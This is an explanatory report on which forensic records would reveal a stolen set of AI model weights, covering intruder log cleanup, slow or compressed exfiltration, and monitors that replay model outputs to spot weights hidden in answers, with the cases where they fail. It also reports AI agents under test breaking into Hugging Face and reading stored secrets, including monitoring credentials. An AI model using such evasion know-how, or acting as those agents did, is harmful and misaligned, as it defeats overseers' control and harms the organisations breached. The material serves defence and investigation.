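An intruder can usually delete a user's command history from that user's own account, but clearing event logs, shadow copies or SRUM requires administrator rights. Someone who moved the weights through a file server and a workstation has to clean up both machines. A hurried intruder may not have time to do all this.

Cleaning up also creates new evidence, such as the Prefetch file of a secure-deletion tool. If the intruder deletes that file, the change journal may record the deletion. If they delete the journal too, the new journal's earliest records date from the night of the theft.

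Each step also gives security software another chance to raise an alert. If every deletion has the same independent chance *q* of triggering one, then for *n* deletions:

chance of at least one alert = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each deletion has a 2% chance of being noticed, an intruder who deletes ten records has an 18% chance of being noticed, and one who deletes ten on each of three hosts has a 45% chance. These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they aren't in practice, because a method that goes unnoticed on the first host will probably go unnoticed on the others. The figures therefore overstate the risk to an intruder who has tested the method beforehand. They are more accurate for someone improvising on unfamiliar systems.

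The cost rises more sharply for off-host records, because the intruder needs a second compromise to reach them. Some attackers have managed it:

- APT5 cleared log files on devices that provide remote access to company networks (MITRE).
- The North Korean Lazarus Group routinely deleted logs on a router it had compromised (MITRE).
- Storm-0501 deleted snapshots, storage accounts and backup services in victims' cloud accounts (MITRE).
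- VOID MANTICORE deleted virtual machines from the platform that ran them (MITRE).

Deleting a whole storage account is easy to notice, so it suits an extortionist better than a spy. None of the four examples involves a provider's own billing meter or an internet carrier's records.

### Whether AI lowers the cost

Recent reports differ in tone on how much AI has changed intrusions. Sophos (2026), which analysed 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, concluded that AI was "adding scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers". Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes AI as a "massive friction reducer" that attackers began to use routinely in 2025. It also says that much of this use happens on the attackers' own systems, where investigators can't observe it.

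Both assessments cover intrusions in general, so any effect on the removal of traces is an inference. Not knowing that SRUM or Amcache exists hinders an intruder, but an AI model that can explain Windows forensics to an investigator can also explain it to an intruder. The protection from obscurity is therefore likely to weaken first. An intruder would still need administrator rights on each host and a separate way into the flow collector or the backup server, although AI may help them get those too.

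## Which records would show a copied set of model weights

A theft of model weights leaves different traces depending on the route the data takes. In the five cases below, the intruder has administrator rights on the hosts involved and has cleaned their security logs, but does not control the network equipment or the monitoring server. The organisation keeps flow records and polls its switches, and investigators arrive a week after the copy ends.

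- Linux server: the one-terabyte example, sent straight to an outside address from a storage server
- Workstation: the same terabyte, passed through a researcher's Windows workstation on its way out
- Cloud copy: a terabyte copied from a storage bucket to an outsider's account in the same cloud region
- Slow copy: the same weights, compressed to 144 GB and sent from the Linux server over four weeks
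- External drive: a terabyte copied to a drive plugged into a Windows workstation, which reads the weights over the internal network

| Record | Linux server | Workstation | Cloud copy | Slow copy | External drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux byte counters | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Saved Linux performance history | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
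| SRUM | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Windows program caches | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Windows records of connected drives | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| File-system traces | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Earlier copies of the cleaned logs | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
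| Flow records at the network's edge | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Switch and storage telemetry | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Cloud usage report | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Bucket access log | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |

"Likely" means that the record would probably contain a trace that an investigator could distinguish from normal activity, though the trace would not by itself prove theft. The ratings are judgements, because nobody appears to have staged these thefts and counted what survived. They assume that only the cloud copy involves rented equipment. If the Linux server were a cloud virtual machine, the provider's usage report would be one of the best records of the first case.

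### Straight from the Linux server

The router's flow records are the best evidence because root access to the server doesn't give access to them, and they include the destination. The server's byte counters should agree with them unless someone has restarted the server. Rating those counters as "likely" assumes that outside traffic has its own network card. On a shared card, normal traffic could hide the terabyte in both the server's counters and the switch's.

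A saved performance history could date the copy to within minutes, if the server was collecting one and the clean-up missed it.

To connect the terabyte with the weights, an investigator can list what else on the server could account for a transfer of that size. Suppose the server holds a 1 TB model, a 40 TB training dataset and 300 GB of backups. A transfer of 1.03 TB fits the model, but the intruder could also have taken about a fortieth of the dataset. If the weights' last-read time is 22:00, when no authorised load was due, the dataset is a much less likely explanation.

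### Through a Windows workstation

An intruder might copy the weights through a workstation because the storage server has no route to the internet. This leaves more evidence for investigators. SRUM on the workstation should show about a terabyte received and a terabyte sent, and the program caches can help identify the program responsible. A workstation's switch port usually carries little traffic, so a terabyte in each direction stands out there too.

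Nobody has published a test of SRUM's accuracy, but here the switch and the router counted the same bytes independently. If all three totals agree within a few percent, any error in SRUM's count hardly matters.

The flow records at the network's edge now contain the workstation's address instead of the server's. An investigator who relied on them alone would look for a terabyte of files on the wrong machine. Evidence of the transfer from the server to the workstation has to come from SRUM, the switches or the storage system.

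Timing can also show where to look next. If the data arrived and left during the same hours, the program probably passed it straight on, and the workstation's disk may contain no trace of the file. If it arrived on Sunday and left on Monday, it was stored somewhere in the meantime, so the master file table and the change journal are worth searching.

### To another account in the same cloud region

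Most of the records do not show the copy in this case because the weights never cross the organisation's network. The intruder may have used the host only to steal credentials for the bucket, so even complete host logs might not have shown the copy. The uncharged transfer looks like routine model loading on the usage report.

If the weights have their own bucket, the usage report is still worth checking against the schedule of authorised loads. If the bucket is an archive that nobody normally reads, a terabyte of reads would stand out even without that check.

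A bucket access log would establish whether the weights were copied, but it is rated only "possible" because the customer may not have turned it on, or the intruder may have deleted it. Delivering the log to an account with different administrators prevents the intruder from deleting it. Without the log, investigators depend on the provider's records of the outsider's account.

### How small a stolen model can be

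An argument based on the quantity of data sent assumes that the investigator knows roughly how much a thief has to send. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by a factor of up to four, but the compressed model must still run quickly. A thief can compress the weights more aggressively, accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

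Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open language model with 16-bit weights. They compressed the weights, losing some information, then trained the model on a billion tokens (pieces of words), about 0.01% as many as were used to create it. They evaluated the resulting model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

The table applies their compression levels to the one-terabyte example, which has a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each. Compression by a factor of 14 relative to 16-bit weights therefore shrinks the terabyte only by a factor of 7.

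| Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score (originally 56.5%) | Size of a trillion parameters | Time at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, as in the example | 2 times | Not tested | 1,000 GB | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 254 GB | 34 minutes |
| 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 144 GB | 19 minutes |
| 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 73 GB | 10 minutes |
| 0.1 | 160 times | Not tested | 12.5 GB | 100 seconds |

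The paper rounds the 1.15-bit result up to a factor of 16 and describes the loss as minimal. The exam score supports that description, but the model became clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its error rising from 3.28 to 3.69. A model that started from random weights and received the same further training scored 25.6%, so the compressed copy preserved most of what the original had learned.

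The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B, with about seven billion parameters, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. It had only 50 million tokens of further training, which may explain part of the loss. The factor of 160 comes from Llama-3-70B, where the researchers measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but didn't run the full evaluations. Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model still works well after this much compression, so defenders can use 144 GB as a cautious planning figure, but it isn't an established minimum.

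Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression would affect a thief who hides weights in a model's answers to users, a much narrower channel than an ordinary upload. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters on a service that produces text and images, compressing the weights by a factor of 32 cuts the time needed to copy them out from about 118 days to less than four. If the defender has a fixed 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the total chance of detection falls from 11% to 0.4%. They acknowledge that a fixed daily chance doesn't account for the possibility that a busier intruder might be easier to notice.

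### A compressed copy over four weeks

Spread evenly over 28 days, 144 GB comes to about 5.1 GB a day, or 60 KB per second. An alarm for transfers above 20 GB a day would not go off. In a ten-minute performance history, the extra traffic would not stand out from software updates and other small transfers.

Totals over a long period are more useful. If the server's outside interface normally sends 5 GB a day, the copy would add about 144 GB to the kernel's counter, doubling the four-week total. On an interface that sends 500 GB a day, the increase is 1%, which is too small to rely on. Flow records can be more useful because they separate the traffic by destination. An investigator who adds up a month of records might find that one unfamiliar address received 144 GB, with a sampling error of less than 1%. This rates only as "possible" because the intruder may have used several destinations.

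After compression, the copy's size also no longer matches that of the original weights. A 144 GB file could contain almost anything, so the investigator needs a second record that connects it to the weights.

Records of reads from storage are the best candidate, because an intruder can compress the weights to reduce what leaves the network but must read the whole terabyte to do so. If the weights are on a separate storage system, its telemetry could still show a full read that matches no authorised load. The compression also takes a great deal of computing, which defenders might detect, as Brown and colleagues note. Hours of heavy processor use would be suspicious on a storage server that normally does little computation. The compressed file may also leave traces in the file system.

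A copy that takes longer is also more likely to leave evidence in a backup. If the copying takes one night, the nightly backup might run before the intruder's first sign-in and miss everything. Over four weeks, 28 backups would run, and at least one should include entries from the theft unless the intruder cleaned the logs before every backup.

### On an external drive

Copying a terabyte to a drive that writes 200 MB per second takes about 83 minutes and sends no data out of the network, so investigators who rely on egress records would miss the copy.

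SRUM and the switch port would both show that the workstation received about 1 TB without sending a similar amount. Either the data is still on the workstation, which an examiner can check, or somebody deleted it or carried it out. Windows records external storage devices in its registry, and the host's diagnostic telemetry files can include their connections. If a drive first appears on the same evening as the unexplained terabyte, the drive and transfer records together are strong evidence of copying, though neither lists the files on the drive.

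Program caches are less reliable here because a person can copy files with File Explorer, which runs on every Windows desktop anyway.

Plugging the drive straight into the storage server leaves less evidence, because no network device records the copy. If the server was collecting figures for each disk, its performance history may include a disk that appeared for 83 minutes. Otherwise investigators have to rely on the building's door records and cameras. Compression also makes physical removal easier to overlook, since 144 GB fits on an ordinary memory stick.

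### Weights hidden in a model's ordinary answers

A server that runs a model has to send answers to users, so no organisation can close that channel completely. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Flow records would then show normal amounts of traffic to normal customers, so investigators would have to examine the content of the answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a model's outputs for signs that someone is copying its weights. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called the *seed*. A trusted server that runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. A different token may mean that someone interfered.

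A mismatch can also occur when nobody is hiding data, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. The monitor therefore has to judge how plausible each mismatch is. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited what an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the information sent. At that limit, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of answers a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

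The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 0.01, but its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. That hundredfold difference would matter to anyone reviewing the alerts. The 200-day figure also holds only if the thief needs the full terabyte. Copying 144 GB under the same limit would take about 29 days.

A patient intruder may leave too little evidence in any single answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add the evidence up across answers. Their monitor checks whether each answer contains a mismatch at a place where the two leading tokens were not close to a tie. It first measures how often this happens in normal traffic, and sets *q* somewhat above that rate to be safe. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer:

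new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ(A − q)]

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The factor λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, and depends only on earlier answers. If *q* is 5% and λ is 2, each answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.9, and each one without multiplies it by 0.9. If 30% of answers contain a mismatch, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 22 answers. At the normal rate, it tends to shrink.

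The real monitor runs seven versions of this calculation, each with a different definition of "close to a tie", and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs, provided that normal traffic stays like the traffic used for calibration. A new kind of user or a software change could break that condition.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model, under two assumptions about the intruder:

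| Model | Caught when the intruder lacks the seed | Caught when the intruder has the seed, from the slowest leak to the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught an intruder without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm on normal traffic. But the researchers made the streams by resampling a limited set of answers, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials would be.

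On OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor almost always missed an intruder who had the seed. Both are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. In normal operation, about 1.7% of their tokens failed to match the replay, compared with about 0.5% for the other two models, and this noise made the intruder harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design itself is the cause. Still, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 also uses only part of its parameters for each task, so the monitor's poor results on these two models may be the more relevant ones for large models.

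The failure on Qwen3-30B-A3B is consistent with the earlier result on the same model. The first paper sets an upper limit on how fast weights can leak unnoticed, and the second confirms that some leaks below that limit do go unnoticed.

### What AI developers have published

In 2024, the US research organisation RAND published a report that gave developers a common scale for securing model weights. According to a summary by Rinberg and colleagues, the scale has five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state-level attackers.

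In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave its internal systems. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that model weights are large enough that a low limit makes a full copy slow, and that security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth. The company expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. Its accompanying report also lists two-party authorization, which requires a second person's approval, and says that the security measures protect the weights against non-state attackers.

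How well a limit on outbound data protects model weights depends on the size of the smallest useful copy. If the limit leaves an intruder 20 GB a day, a terabyte of weights takes 50 days to copy out, but a 144 GB compressed version takes about a week. A defender should therefore base the limit on the compressed size.

To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out how data normally leaves its systems, and it says this has improved detection and response. An investigator would also need that knowledge as a baseline.

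The May 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a January 2027 target for "eyes on everything", which means keeping comprehensive, central records of all critical AI development that AI would search for signs of threats. The roadmap also lists research on "provable inference". Anthropic doubts that isolated networks will be feasible within one to two years. It has removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers.

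In August 2026, OpenAI published the security changes it was making after AI agents it was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says that the company is restricting outbound connections from research clusters to approved destinations, detecting exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes, and setting a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists tighter control of access to weights and better collection of security logs.

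After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the model mainly responsible into restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations. This should help a future investigator as well as prevent theft, because fewer copies leave fewer places where someone could have a legitimate reason to read the weights.

Central records help only while the intruder can't reach them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert.

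### During the copy, and months afterwards

A record can be excellent for reconstructing a theft but useless for stopping one:

| Record | During the copy | A week later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Useful if software checks them as they arrive | Usually available | Available only with a long retention window |
| SRUM and sysstat | Nobody normally watches them | Usually available | Normally gone |
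| Storage telemetry | Useful if software compares reads with the job schedule | Detailed readings may remain | Averages at best |
| Cloud usage report | Up to a day late | Available | Usually available |
| Model answers, with prompts and seeds | Useful if a trusted server replays them | Available if stored | Available if stored |

Copying the 144 GB version takes only 19 minutes at full speed, so if the router has a 30-minute timer for long flows, the collector may receive no record of the copy until it is over. A one-minute timer would give a much earlier warning, but both timers give the same total when investigators reconstruct the copy a week later.

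An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI software that correlated signals in the company's security telemetry with detecting the intrusion. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its investigators reconstructed the intrusion by matching the company's platform logs with logs the agents had left on an outside computer.

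That investigation began within days, but espionage often comes to light only months after the break-in. By then, SRUM and sysstat would normally have discarded the evidence if the intruder took the weights in the first month.

The records of a slow copy can expire piece by piece. Suppose an organisation keeps flow records for 90 days and learns of the four-week copy 75 days after it ended. Only records from the last 15 days of the transfer remain, and they account for 77 GB. An investigator who didn't notice that the records begin partway through the transfer would report about half the true amount.

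An organisation could also use the replay test to check months-old traffic after a suspicion arises, if it has stored the prompts, the answers, the seeds and a working copy of the model and its software. Storing users' conversations for that long reduces their privacy.

If the stolen model turns up, investigators may not need the victim's records. Brown and colleagues tested a *forensic watermark*, a small pattern of changes to the weights that encodes when and where a particular copy was stored. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. They could still recover the whole 128-bit message without errors after further training had altered the weights, but they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. Heavy compression also changes the weights, so a watermark meant to identify a compressed copy should be tested against compression too.
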